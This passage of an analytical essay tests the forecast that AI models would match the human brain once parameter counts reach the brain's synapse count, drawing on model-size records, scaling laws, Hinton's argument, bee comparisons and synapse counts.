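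Google's Switch Transformer, the newest model at the time, seemed to confirm his rate. Released in January 2021, it had 1.6 trillion parameters, nine times as many as GPT-3 had eight months earlier, which again means a doubling every two and a half months. But the Switch Transformer was a mixture of experts and GPT-3 was a dense model, so the comparison is between two different designs. The still faster trend in *Moore’s Law, but on Spice* also relied on the Switch Transformer. The post's own data, from the final release of GPT-2 in November 2019 to the Switch Transformer, show tenfold growth in nearly five months, not three.

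Huang's talk also contained a reason to doubt the forecast. He said that training a trillion-parameter model would take three to four months on Selene, Nvidia's supercomputer and then the fifth fastest in the world. A dense model with 125 trillion parameters, trained on the same amount of text, would need 125 times as much arithmetic, or more than thirty years on Selene. Selene consisted of four "SuperPOD" systems, and a new full-sized SuperPOD cost $60 million. To finish in three to four months, a developer would have needed about 500 of them, for roughly $30 billion. Better chips would have reduced that cost, but hardly by a factor of 100 in two years.

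### Cerebras and the GPT-4 rumour

In August 2021 the chip start-up Cerebras announced what it called the world's first "brain-scale" AI system. The company put the human brain at about 100 trillion synapses and described parameters as "synapse equivalents", assuming without argument that one parameter is equivalent to one synapse. The system could store models of up to 120 trillion parameters in 2.4 petabytes of memory outside the chip. That is 20 bytes per parameter, ten times the size of a 16-bit number, because training requires storing other values for each parameter besides its current one.

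This was a claim about capacity, since nobody had a model of that size to run. Cerebras founder Andrew Feldman told Knight (*A New Chip Cluster Will Make Massive AI Models Possible*, 2021) that the company had tested the system with "synthetic parameters" and had not trained a model.

Cerebras was also inconsistent about how fast models were growing. Feldman told VentureBeat (2021) that the largest models had grown a thousandfold in two years, but the company's press release gave three years for the same growth. Starting from 1 trillion parameters, models would reach 100 trillion by the end of 2022 at the faster rate and by August 2023 at the slower one.

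Neither Huang nor Cerebras said that a model with 100 trillion parameters would match a person. They left readers to infer equal ability from equal size. Rick Stevens of Argonne National Laboratory, whom Cerebras quoted in its release, said that more parameters had brought better results in language models. Knight asked Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI and an investor in Cerebras, whether a GPT model a hundred times larger would necessarily be smarter. Altman replied that it was hard to be sure but that he was "optimistic".

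*Extrapolating GPT-N performance* handled that step more carefully. It used test scores that OpenAI had published with GPT-3, for eight models of different sizes, to project how larger models would score on each test. Its author warned that these projections could not be derived directly from the known "scaling laws", because those describe how well a model predicts the next token rather than how well it performs the tasks in the tests. Such a forecast is more informative than a date for parity because it can be wrong about ability even when its assumptions about size are right.

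In his most influential remark, Feldman told Knight, "From talking to OpenAI, GPT-4 will be about 100 trillion parameters," and added that it would not be ready for several years. He was passing on a private conversation in the same week that his company announced hardware for models of that size. He may have accurately reported what someone at OpenAI then hoped to build, but his business also gave him a reason to believe the number.

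In September 2021, the blogger who did most to spread the remark published an article headlined "GPT-4 Will Have 100 Trillion Parameters—500x the Size of GPT-3". He dropped Feldman's "about" and, in the text, changed "several years" to "a few years". According to his essay *The Algorithmic Bridge's GPT-4*, the article drew about 100,000 views, mostly through Google searches, and for a while it was the only source besides Knight's.

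Altman denied the figure soon afterwards, at an online meetup where he had asked participants not to share his remarks. The blogger published a correction in April 2022, which drew about twice as many views as the original article. But other people later turned the number into a chart with a small GPT-3 beside an enormous GPT-4. The chart spread much further when ChatGPT became popular at the end of 2022, and two versions together reached 5 million views on Twitter. *The Decoder's OpenAI CEO dampens expectations for GPT-4 and AI text detectors* reproduces one widely shared post, which promised that GPT-4 would make ChatGPT "look like a toy".

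When an interviewer asked Altman about the claim in January 2023, he called it "complete bullshit", Futurism reported. Fortune (2023) quotes him as saying that people were "begging to be disappointed" because they expected artificial general intelligence. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, posted a parody of the chart.

OpenAI released GPT-4 that March and has never disclosed its size. In a speech a year later, Huang put OpenAI's best model at about 1.8 trillion parameters, which matches earlier leaks about GPT-4 and is less than a fiftieth of the rumoured figure. According to The Decoder, Cerebras advertised its next system, the CS-3, for models of up to 24 trillion parameters, a fifth of what it had advertised in 2021.

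### The record of model sizes

Until 2022 most developers published the sizes of their models. The largest dense model with a disclosed size is probably still Google's PaLM, from April 2022, which had 540 billion parameters, only about three times as many as GPT-3. Meta's largest Llama model of 2024 was smaller, at 405 billion.

Mixtures of experts became much larger, though not steadily. In October 2021 researchers at Alibaba announced M6-10T, a model with 10 trillion parameters, which they had trained in ten days on 512 graphics chips. To reduce computation, they first trained a smaller network whose layers all shared one set of parameters, then gave each layer its own copy to train further. M6-10T was only slightly behind Huang's trend. But Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, had 2.8 trillion parameters, just over a quarter as many as M6-10T.

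The leading American companies no longer publish the sizes of their models, so a model larger than Kimi K3 may well be in use. Executives occasionally give figures, but nobody outside their companies can check them. Besides Huang's statement about OpenAI, Elon Musk said in November 2025 that his company's Grok 3 and Grok 4 were based on a model with 3 trillion parameters, and that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion.

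In 2026 Bojie Li, chief scientist of the start-up Pine AI, tried to infer undisclosed sizes from what models know. A network can store only a limited number of unrelated facts per parameter, and it cannot work out something like the founding year of a college from other facts. Li therefore assembled 1,400 questions in seven tiers of difficulty, from the capital of Portugal to the research fields of little-known computer scientists. A model gained a point for a correct answer, lost one for a wrong answer and got nothing for declining to answer. Li then fitted a line to the average scores of 89 models of known size, the largest with 1.6 trillion parameters:

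score = 0.132 + 0.147 × log₁₀ (parameters in billions).

Solving this for the number of parameters gives an estimate of a model's size from its score. Li estimated 9.7 trillion parameters for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 5.3 trillion for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

Benjamin and Lawrence reran Li's code and found that these estimates depended heavily on an error. The code raised every negative tier score to zero, although Li's paper said it didn't. Small models often guess when they lack the answer, so this change hid their worst results and made the fitted line too flat. On a flat line, a small lead in score implies a huge lead in size. An extra 0.1 points multiplied Li's estimate by almost five, but by only a little over two with the negative scores restored.

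Benjamin and Lawrence also removed 131 questions that were ambiguous or had wrong answers. One asked which country Cape Simpson is in, but Greenland, Alaska and Antarctica each have a cape of that name. After both corrections, the estimates were about 1.5 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5 and about 1.1 trillion for Claude Opus 4.7, a later version of Anthropic's model. The margin of error for a single model grew from a factor of 3.0 to 5.7. Benjamin and Lawrence do not present the new figures as the true sizes. They think the basic idea is sound, but take the large difference between the two sets of results as a sign that the method is not yet reliable.

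Li also found that in mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters explained 79 per cent of the variation in factual knowledge, compared with 51 per cent for the number of active parameters. This favours using the total count when comparing parameters with synapses as information storage. Models of a given size had not become better at recalling rare facts between 2023 and April 2026, and this result held in every check by Benjamin and Lawrence.

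| Date | Model | Parameters | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | ELMo | 94 million | Disclosed |
| 2018 | BERT-Large | 340 million | Disclosed |
| 2019 | GPT-2 | 1.5 billion | Disclosed |
| 2019 | Megatron-LM | 8.3 billion | Disclosed |
| 2019 | T5 | 11 billion | Disclosed |
| Feb 2020 | Turing-NLG | 17.2 billion | Disclosed |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | 175 billion | Disclosed |
| Jan 2021 | Switch Transformer (mixture of experts) | 1.6 trillion | Disclosed |
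| Oct 2021 | Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | Disclosed |
| Oct 2021 | M6-10T (mixture of experts) | 10 trillion | Disclosed |
| Apr 2022 | PaLM | 540 billion | Disclosed |
| Mar 2023 | GPT-4 | about 1.8 trillion | Huang's statement, 2024 |
| Jul 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | Disclosed |
| Dec 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 (mixture of experts) | 671 billion | Disclosed |
| Jul 2025 | Kimi K2 (mixture of experts) | 1 trillion | Disclosed |
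| Jul 2025 | Grok 4 | 3 trillion | Musk's statement, 2025 |
| 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro (mixture of experts) | 1.6 trillion | Disclosed |
| 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 9.7 trillion, or 1.5 trillion after corrections | Outside estimates: Li; Benjamin and Lawrence |
| Jul 2026 | Kimi K3 (mixture of experts) | 2.8 trillion | Disclosed |

With these data, Huang's calculation gives a very different date for parity, the end of 2034. Kimi K3 has 16 times as many parameters as GPT-3, which is four doublings in 74 months, or one every 18.5 months. Parameter counts would have to grow about 45-fold from there to reach 125 trillion, which would take another 5.5 doublings, or about 101 months.

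| Growth measured between | Months per doubling | Parity with 125 trillion synapses |
|---|---|---|
| ELMo and GPT-3 (Huang's rate) | 2.5 | 2022 |
| GPT-3 and GPT-5.5, at Li's 9.7 trillion | 12 | early 2030 |
| GPT-3 and Kimi K3 | 18.5 | late 2034 |
| GPT-3 and GPT-5.5, at the corrected 1.5 trillion | 23 | 2038 |
| PaLM and later dense models of disclosed size | no growth | no date |

Even the highest estimate of GPT-5.5's parameter count is less than a tenth of the brain's synapse count, so Huang's date is wrong whichever figure is right. Slower growth also makes the uncertainty in the synapse count matter more. If the brain has 1,000 trillion synapses, a model would match it about seven or eight months later at Huang's growth rate, but nearly five years later at the rate from GPT-3 to Kimi K3.

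### Systems that held 100 trillion parameters

Two research groups loaded 100 trillion or more parameters into a computer before Huang's deadline. The first, a team from the Chinese video company Kuaishou and its partners, described a recommendation system called Persia in November 2021. Such systems keep a table with a row of numbers for each user, video or product. These numbers count as parameters because training adjusts them, but each prediction uses only a few rows. The team artificially enlarged a public advertising dataset until the table held 100 trillion parameters, to show that their software could handle a table of that size.

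The second system, BaGuaLu, was much closer to a language model. In 2022 researchers from Tsinghua University and partner institutions described adapting the training of large mixture-of-experts models to a new Chinese Sunway supercomputer, using more than 37 million processor cores. They ran a model with 14.5 trillion parameters at over 10¹⁸ operations per second. They showed that the machine could also run training steps on a model with 174 trillion parameters, which they compared to the number of synapses in a human brain.

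The BaGuaLu researchers measured how fast the machine could train, but they did not train the 174-trillion-parameter model enough for anyone to use it or test what it had learned. Like IBM's simulation ten years earlier, the run did not show what a fully trained model of that size could do.

Huang's forecast missed if it is read as a claim about trained language models such as GPT-3, whose growth he was discussing. By the end of 2023, no one had announced a usable one with even a fifth of the parameters he predicted. A generous judge could still count the forecast as met, because he said only that models of that size would exist.

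### Why growth slowed

The growth from 2018 to 2020 came partly from a one-time rise in spending. ELMo was a cheap research project, whereas training GPT-3 cost millions of dollars. Developers could raise their budgets quickly while they were small, but another 700-fold increase in the size of dense models would have cost billions. Dense models had already fallen behind Huang's trend by October 2021, when Microsoft and Nvidia announced Megatron-Turing NLG, which had 530 billion parameters. At Huang's rate, it would have had nearly 20 trillion.

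In March 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind reported training more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text to find the best use of a fixed amount of training compute. OpenAI had earlier advised that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and text should instead grow equally, each by a factor of about 3.2. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It did better on most tasks than DeepMind's Gopher, which had four times as many parameters and had used the same amount of compute.

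Chinchilla's ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter became a common rule of thumb. Applied to the usual formula for training compute, it gives

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × (20 × parameters) = 120 × parameters².

A dense model with 100 trillion parameters would therefore need 2,000 trillion training tokens, more than a hundred times what Meta used for its largest Llama model. Training it would take about 1.2 × 10³⁰ FLOP, roughly ten thousand times as much as the largest training runs of 2025. For a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, about the largest that year, the best size for a dense model is about 0.9 trillion parameters.

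Cost probably contributed more to the slowdown than Chinchilla did, though many people attribute it mostly to Chinchilla. From GPT-3 to the largest runs of 2025, training compute grew at least 300-fold. Under OpenAI's older advice, a 300-fold increase would have made the best model about 70 times larger than GPT-3, or 12 trillion parameters, which is a tenth of what Huang expected. The Chinchilla findings by Hoffmann and colleagues reduced the best size severalfold, but even without them, developers could not have afforded a dense model with nearly as many parameters as the brain has synapses.

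Large models are also expensive to use. At 16 bits each, 100 trillion parameters fill 200 terabytes, so a company would need 2,500 of the 80-gigabyte chips that Nvidia sold in 2021 to hold one copy. A dense model of that size would also do nearly 600 times as much arithmetic per token as GPT-3. A developer with millions of users can save money by training a smaller model on more tokens than the Chinchilla rule gives for its size. Meta, for example, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on about 15 trillion tokens, over ninety times the number given by the rule.

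In February 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, which it described as its largest model so far, without saying how large. It charged outside developers $75 per million input tokens, thirty times the price of GPT-4o. Less than five months later, it stopped offering them the model, having released a cheaper one that it said performed about as well or better for many purposes.

Mixtures of experts reduce the arithmetic by using only some of their parameters for each token. Kimi K2 used 32 billion of its trillion parameters per token, less than a fifth of what GPT-3 used. But each copy of the model still has to fit into memory, and a larger total does not guarantee a better model. In 2021, Google's researchers built two versions of the Switch Transformer, one with a quarter as many parameters as the other but about ten times as much arithmetic per token. The version with fewer parameters did better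 on a test of reading comprehension.

From late 2024, developers also used their computing budgets to train models to reason. They reward a model for correct answers to problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming, and it learns to write long chains of intermediate steps before it answers. Increasing a model's size then adds more computation per answer, because a model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning has to use its active parameters 10,000 times before the user gets an answer.

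### The forecast for 2028

One prominent forecast from parameter counts is still open. In a profile of the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Time (2023) wrote that at the current rate of growth, AI systems could take less than five years to reach 100 trillion connections, about as many as the human brain has. Hinton had recently come to think that digital intelligence might already be better than the brain and was "just not scaled up quite as big". If he was right, AI could match people well before it had as many connections as the brain. The profile was part of the TIME100 AI list, which *How We Chose the TIME100 Most Influential People in AI* (Jacobs, 2023) introduced on 7 September 2023, so the five years end in September 2028.

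Models would have to double in size every five months to get from Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters to 100 trillion by then. That is nearly four times as fast as they have grown since GPT-3. If Li's estimate of 9.7 trillion for GPT-5.5 is right, doubling every eight or nine months would be enough. Either rate would be much faster than the recent trend, so the forecast will probably be wrong. It is most likely to come true through a mixture of experts with a very large number of sub-networks, since a developer can add these without greatly increasing the arithmetic per token. Such a model would have as many parameters as the brain has synapses, but might use less than a hundredth of them at a time.

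## Observed abilities of models and animals at known sizes

Nobody has trained and tested a language model with 100 trillion parameters, so the claim that equal size brings equal ability is untested at full scale. Smaller models allow a partial test. If the claim is right, a model with 3 per cent as many parameters as the brain has synapses should be far less able than a person, and two models of the same size should be about equally able.

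### Kimi K3 at 3 per cent of the brain's count

Kimi K3 suits this test because Moonshot AI has published both its size and its weights. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, which is 2.8 per cent of 100 trillion synapses. The model card, *Kimi K3*, gives 104 billion active parameters, so the model uses only about 0.1 per cent as many parameters for each token as the brain has synapses.

Moonshot AI's announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), compares the model with two closed ones that the company considers stronger overall. All scores are percentages.

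| Test | Task | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | | 2.8 trillion | undisclosed | undisclosed |
| GPQA Diamond | graduate-level science questions | 93.5 | 92.6 | 94.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | expert questions from many fields | 43.5 | 53.3 | 44.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | jobs done by typing commands to a computer | 88.3 | 84.6 | 88.8 |
| BrowseComp | finding obscure facts on the web | 91.2 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
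| PerceptionBench | basic visual perception | 58.5 | 57.2 | 59.7 |
| ZeroBench, best of five tries | very hard questions about images | 23 | 23 | 17 |

When OpenAI gave the GPQA Diamond questions to people with doctorates in the relevant subjects in 2024, they got about 70 per cent right. Moonshot AI had Kimi K3 reproduce a known set of relations in astrophysics. The model checked more than 20 papers against each other, found inconsistencies in published formulas and wrote over 3,000 lines of code. The task took about two hours, and the company thinks an experienced researcher would have needed one to two weeks.

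Kimi K3 is less reliable at office work. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a test in which models search thousands of files and produce documents such as spreadsheets and presentations. Kimi K3 met 51 per cent of the grading criteria, second to Claude Fable 5, which met 56 per cent.

The two closed models show how close Kimi K3 is to the best systems of its time. Their parameter counts are secret, so they can't be used to relate ability to size.

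In October 2026 Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes as Kimi K3 with much more "post-training", the reward-based training that follows the main run. Its download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, the same as Kimi K3. On one version of Artificial Analysis's overall index, Kimi K3 scores 44, Kimi K3.1 Pro 55 and Claude Opus 5.5 58, according to Schock (2026), in *Aufholjagd 🐉 Kimi K3.1 Pro rückt Claude Opus 5.5 auf die Pelle*. Post-training therefore closed 11 points of the 14-point gap with Claude Opus 5.5 without adding parameters. Newer closed models have since moved ahead, and by early December the best of them led Kimi K3.1 Pro by 11 to 12 points, as EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports.

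Kimi K3 is nearly three times the size of Kimi K2.6 and much better at office work, but nobody can tell from the scores how much of the improvement came from size. Moonshot AI also changed the design and the training data, and it estimates that these changes made its use of computing about 2.5 times as efficient.

### Hinton's argument from a trillion connections

In spring 2023, Geoffrey Hinton said that ChatGPT's technology had between 500 billion and a trillion connections, yet GPT-4 knew "hundreds of times more" than any one person. He suggested that it might have a "much better learning algorithm" than the brain (both remarks reported in Hamilton (2023), *The 'godfather of AI' says he's scared tech will get smarter*). He repeated the argument on television that October, in CBS News' *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton on the promise, risks* (2023), citing a trillion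 connections for the largest chatbots and 100 trillion for the brain.

The argument is that a chatbot holds more knowledge than a brain in fewer connections, so it must store more per connection and must therefore have a better way of learning.

The first step is hard to dispute, although Hinton's figures are loose. In a panel discussion at MIT the same month, he said GPT-4 knew about 10,000 times as much as a person (recorded by CBMM, 2023). With a hundredth as many connections, knowing "hundreds of times" as much means storing tens of thousands of times as much knowledge per connection, and knowing 10,000 times as much means storing a million times as much. Hinton had measured neither figure, but even if a chatbot knew only as much as one well-read person, it would store a hundred times as much per connection. Treating one parameter as equivalent to one synapse is therefore clearly wrong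 for factual knowledge.

The second step is much weaker, because models read so much more than people do. Moonshot AI trained a model of the size Hinton had in mind on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to *Kimi K2* (2025). That is nearly 12 trillion words. A person who meets 10⁸ to 10⁹ words by adulthood has read or heard between a 12,000th and a 120,000th as much. So even a chatbot that knew 10,000 times as much as a person would have learned less from each word, by a factor of between 1.2 and 12. One that knew only hundreds of times as much would have learned far less. (People also learn by looking and doing, which a count of words ignores. Counting that experience would make the human result less impressive.)

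On the MIT panel, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, compared the internet to the coal and oil that happened to be in the ground when people needed them for the Industrial Revolution.

The brain may also store so little per connection because it takes in few words for its size. By adulthood, a person has at least 100,000 synapses for every word they have heard or read, whereas Kimi K2 has about 15 tokens of training text for every parameter. With so many synapses per word, the brain would have little need to store knowledge compactly.

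In reply to the complaint that neural networks need more data than people, Hinton said that people used to compare an MIT undergraduate with an untrained network, and the undergraduate naturally needed fewer examples. He said most of the difference disappears when the undergraduate and a large trained model are given the same new task, because both start with a great deal of background knowledge. That is a good reply for new tasks, but the model needed trillions of tokens to acquire its background knowledge, while the undergraduate needed about twenty years of ordinary life, plus whatever evolution had built in.

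Knowledge is also only one ability. Pietro Perona, who studies computer vision at Caltech, told the panel that no machine came close to even "a lousy biologist" at planning and interpreting experiments. That gap has since narrowed. When Moonshot AI asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to build a simulation of human walking, the model found that changing the reward did not improve how the figure moved its arms. It stopped adjusting the reward and ran tests on the simulator's physics instead. The experiment was simple, and experiments are easy to run in a simulator, but the model that designed it has 3 per cent as many parameters as the brain has synapses.

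Perhaps the best-known reply to Hinton is that the brain also has to control a body. A member of the MIT audience argued that brains evolved to control movement, citing the sea squirt, which swims when young, then settles on a rock and digests its own brain because it no longer needs to move. He added that although chatbots could talk, nobody was close to building a robot plumber. If most synapses serve the senses and muscles, a chatbot should be compared only with the remaining synapses.

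This can account for part of the difference but probably not all of it. If nine tenths of the brain's synapses did nothing for language, knowledge or reasoning, the remaining 10 trillion would still be between three and four times Kimi K3's parameter count. Bringing the two counts level would mean excluding more than 97 per cent of the brain's synapses.

The slow progress of robots may also be due more to a lack of data than to network size. In response to the sea-squirt question, OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever said that robots had been expensive and had produced little training data, so the method that worked for language had not been available. He expected this to change within a few years. If he is right, a bigger network would not have helped much. The walking simulation is consistent with this explanation. After 167 rounds of work, Kimi K3.1 Pro had a simulated person who could walk for 11.2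 seconds.

### What strong models still get wrong

Large models have a clear weakness in vision. Kimi K3, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol all failed about two in five questions on PerceptionBench, Moonshot AI's own test of basic visual perception, yet they scored 94 to 96 per cent on MathVision, a set of mathematics problems with pictures. Moonshot AI gives no human score for PerceptionBench, so it is uncertain how far the models are behind people.

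The models' poor vision seems to come more from how they take in images, or from what their developers trained them on, than from a general shortage of parameters. Such a shortage should show up first in hard subjects, but these models do better than specialists on graduate-level science while failing many questions of basic perception. Someone who believes in the synapse count might still think that models may need to grow, because people see well with 100 trillion synapses while models see badly with a few trillion parameters.

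In Moonshot AI's ZeroBench tests, models also scored higher with the same number of parameters when they could write small programs while working on the images. Kimi K3 rose from 23 to 41 per cent, GPT-5.6 Sol from 17 to 35 and Claude Fable 5 from 23 to 46, eliminating between a fifth and a third of each model's failures.

Insects recognise objects, judge distances and steer through clutter with tiny brains, so some kinds of good vision evidently do not require 100 trillion synapses.

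### Bees and hedgehogs

The "beepower", a half-joking unit from 2023, equates one bee with a billion parameters, using the usual rate of one parameter per synapse. A honeybee has about 140,000 neurons in its mushroom bodies, the part of its brain most involved in learning, and 7,000 synapses per neuron would give about a billion synapses. The weak point is the figure of 7,000, which comes from human brains.

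By this measure, GPT-3 has as many parameters as 175 bees have synapses, which is also about the number in a hedgehog's forebrain. PaLM is equivalent to 540 bees, or one chinchilla. Kimi K3 is equivalent to 2,800 bees, and the human neocortex to 140,000.

Although the hedgehog comparison is a joke, anyone who relied on the claim about equal ability in 2019 would have expected a network with 175 billion parameters to be about as clever as a hedgehog. GPT-3 could write a passable news article and do simple translations, but it could not find beetles in the dark or learn anything lasting from a day's experience, as a hedgehog can. GPT-3 has roughly as many parameters as a hedgehog has synapses, but the two share almost no abilities, so there is no sensible way to say which is more able.

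A fair comparison needs a task that both an animal and a network can do. Eleni Shor, posting as guicost, looked for one during an internship at Open Philanthropy and chose sorting pictures into categories after seeing very few examples. Bees are surprisingly good at tasks like this. Researchers have taught them to recognise particular human faces and to tell Monet's paintings from Picasso's.

Shor took the bees' results from a 2004 experiment by Zhang and colleagues. A bee flew into a maze, passed a sample picture, and then saw four pictures on a far wall, each with a tube beside it. Only the tube next to the matching picture led to sugar water. The pictures showed star-shaped flowers, round flowers, plant stems and landscapes, with one training picture of each kind. In training, each bee made about 80 rewarded visits over three days, and the correct picture was always an exact copy of the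 sample. In the test that followed, the correct picture was one the bees had never seen, and it matched the sample only in category. The bees chose correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. The pictures were far enough away to look very blurred to the bees, at roughly 20 by 20 pixels by Shor's estimate.

Shor compared the bees with a 2019 image classifier by Lee and colleagues. Given one 32-by-32-pixel picture from each of five categories, it classified new pictures with 72.8 per cent accuracy. She estimated that the bees would have scored about 55 per cent with five choices. Other networks reached about 90 per cent on the same test, but she chose the least accurate one listed to keep the performance close to that of the bees.

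She then estimated the computing each needed to classify one picture:

1. A bee has about a million neurons and a billion synapses. With the values Carlsmith uses for human neurons, its brain does the equivalent of roughly 1.3 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s.
2. The mushroom bodies make up about a third of the brain, which leaves 4 × 10⁹ FLOP/s for the task.
3. A decision takes about five seconds, so the bee uses 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per picture.
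4. The network uses about 2 × 10⁷ FLOP per picture, a thousandth as much.

Shor put this factor of 1,000 into Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model for forecasting transformative AI (AI with an effect on the world like that of the industrial revolution). The median date moved from about 2050 to about 2035. Shor advised readers to move the date only to 2045, because she had little trust in the factor.

Shor was right to be cautious, mainly because, as she says, the bee's brain can do many other things and the network can do only this task. Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on AI alignment research, added that a bee may know the right answer and still fly somewhere else. He guessed that correcting for such effects would raise the estimate of the computing transformative AI needs about 50-fold, from a thousandth of the brain's to a twentieth. Shor also calls the assumed decision time of five seconds "somewhat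 arbitrary", and a bee that decides in half a second uses a tenth as much computing. Another commenter objected that the comparison counts only the computing used to run the network, when most of the computing goes into training it. Lee and colleagues' network had learned from tens of thousands of labelled pictures before it saw the five examples.

The estimate for the network also seems too low. Shor scaled it from a different network by depth and picture size, and noted that a direct calculation would be better. Lee and colleagues describe a network with four blocks of three layers each, with 64, 160, 320 and 640 channels, which is much wider than her method assumes. Counting operations layer by layer for a 32 by 32 pixel picture gives about 5 × 10⁸ multiplications and as many additions, or about 10⁹ FLOP in total. This reduces the network's advantage from a factor of 1,000 to about 20,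 and Shah's discount would turn it into a small advantage for the bee.

By the same count, the network has about 12 million parameters, while the mushroom bodies have perhaps 330 million synapses. On this one task, then, one parameter was equivalent to about 27 synapses, but that ignores everything else a bee can do. If those other abilities are counted, one parameter per synapse could be about right for bees on picture tasks, even though it is wrong by a factor of a hundred or more for people's knowledge of facts.

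### A small network trained for long

Size and training can partly replace each other, so a developer can reach a given level of performance with a large network trained briefly or a smaller one trained for longer. Chinchilla, for example, outperformed a model four times its size after training on more text. Brains and language models may be a more extreme example, since the brain is much larger than the models but learns from much less data.

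Hoffmann and colleagues, who built Chinchilla, fitted a formula to their results:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ parameters^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ tokens^0.28.

The loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better. The first number is the part of text that no model could predict. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as it reads more. Two very different networks can therefore arrive at the same loss:

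| Network | Parameters | Tokens | Size term | Text term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-sized, with a person's reading | 100 trillion | 1 billion | 0.01 | 1.24 | 2.94 |
| Very small, with Kimi K2's reading | 30 million | 15.5 trillion | 1.17 | 0.08 | 2.94 |

The larger network has over three million times as many parameters and predicts text no better. Later researchers corrected the formula's constants, which raises the small network to about 50 million parameters. The comparison goes far beyond the evidence, since Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the formula to models with at most 16 billion parameters. But regardless of the exact figures, extra size helps very little when a network has too little data to learn from.

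The example also counts against Hinton's conclusion. A language model with 30 million parameters can barely keep a paragraph coherent, while an adult who has encountered a billion words speaks fluently and reasons about what was said. The brain learns far more from a billion words than a network of any size could under the formula. Either its learning algorithm is better when data are scarce, or it gets a lot of help from its senses and from evolution.

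Training can make up for small size only up to a limit, because more training text does not reduce the size term in the formula. A network may also need more connections at the start of training than it needs afterwards. According to one popular account, a large network works because its random initial connections include a small sub-network that happens to be a good starting point, which training then develops. Developers can often delete a large share of a trained network's connections with little harm, and young children have more synapses than adults. If this account is right, a network's final size understates the size it needed to learn.

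Forecasts based on size alone can be seriously wrong, because a larger model may be trained with less compute. Alibaba's M6-10T of 2021 had ten times as many parameters as Kimi K2. Its ten-day training run could have used at most about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP, even on the fastest chips then on sale. Kimi K2's training took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, at least twenty times as much. A forecaster who ranked the two by size would have put them in the wrong order.

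One way to adjust the comparison is to multiply the number of synapses or parameters by the number of words or tokens processed. A brain with 100 trillion synapses that has taken in a billion words scores 10²³. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, scores 5 × 10²², and PaLM, with 540 billion parameters and 780 billion tokens, scores 4 × 10²³. By this measure, models matched the brain between May 2020 and April 2022, more than a decade before the date that parameter counts alone now suggest. That date was too early, because PaLM could not do most of what an educated adult can do.

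Hoffmann and colleagues' formula also suggests that matching the brain's synapse count might achieve little by itself. For a dense model trained on the same text as Kimi K2, the formula predicts that increasing the parameter count from Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion to 100 trillion would lower the loss from 1.80 to 1.78. Training the smaller model on two to seven times as much text would give the same improvement, depending on which version of the formula's constants is right.

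## Measurements of how many synapses there are and how much each stores

Equating one parameter with one synapse requires assumptions about how many synapses a human brain has and how much each can store. Neuroscientists have counted synapses in samples of human brain tissue since at least the 1970s. Measurements of how much a synapse or a parameter can store are more recent, and most fall between 2 and 5 bits.

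### Counting synapses in samples

Nobody has counted every synapse in a human brain. Synapses are less than a thousandth of a millimetre across and so close together that ordinary light microscopes cannot separate them. Researchers therefore count them in small pieces of tissue, usually under an electron microscope, and scale up the count.

*Total regional and global number of synapses in the human brain neocortex* (2001) describes a synapse count in the brains of five young men, taken at autopsy. The researchers chose one hemisphere of each brain at random, divided its neocortex (the folded outer layer) into four regions and measured the volume of each. They then cut small blocks from every region, stained them to make the synapses stand out, and compared pairs of thin sections. They counted a synapse only if it appeared in one section and not in the other, so that they would not count a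 large synapse more than once when it ran through several sections.

Multiplying density by volume and adding up the regions gave an average of 164 trillion synapses. The standard deviation across the five men was 17 per cent, and about two thirds of the variance came from the sampling, which used eight blocks per brain. To check whether synapses disappear between death and preservation, the researchers kept the brains of a dog, a cow and three pigs in morgue-like conditions for two days. They found a drop of 3.9 per cent, small enough to be chance.

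The review *Aging and the human neocortex* (2003) gives a round figure of 150 trillion synapses for the neocortex. It also reports that brain structure differs more between the sexes than between young and old adults, which may be one reason its figure is lower than the average for five men.

Children have a higher density of synapses than adults. *Synaptic density in human frontal cortex* (1979) compares one layer of the frontal cortex in 21 brains, from newborn to age 90. Density peaked at the age of one or two, about 50 per cent above the adult average, then fell until about 16 and stayed level until 72. Four brains aged 74 to 90 had about 13 per cent fewer synapses per cubic millimetre than the adult average. If models grew tenfold every three years, they would take only six months longer to match 50 per cent more synapses.

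### Where 100, 125 and 700 trillion come from

The figure of 125 trillion synapses that Jensen Huang used in 2021 probably comes from Stephen Smith, a Stanford physiologist. In 2010 his group published a new way of imaging synapses, and Medical Xpress' *New imaging method reveals stunning details of brain connections* (2010) quotes him as saying that the human cerebral cortex alone has more than 125 trillion. Huang applied this figure to the whole brain. Smith's group had tested its method on mouse tissue, so the human figure was background to the study, not a result.

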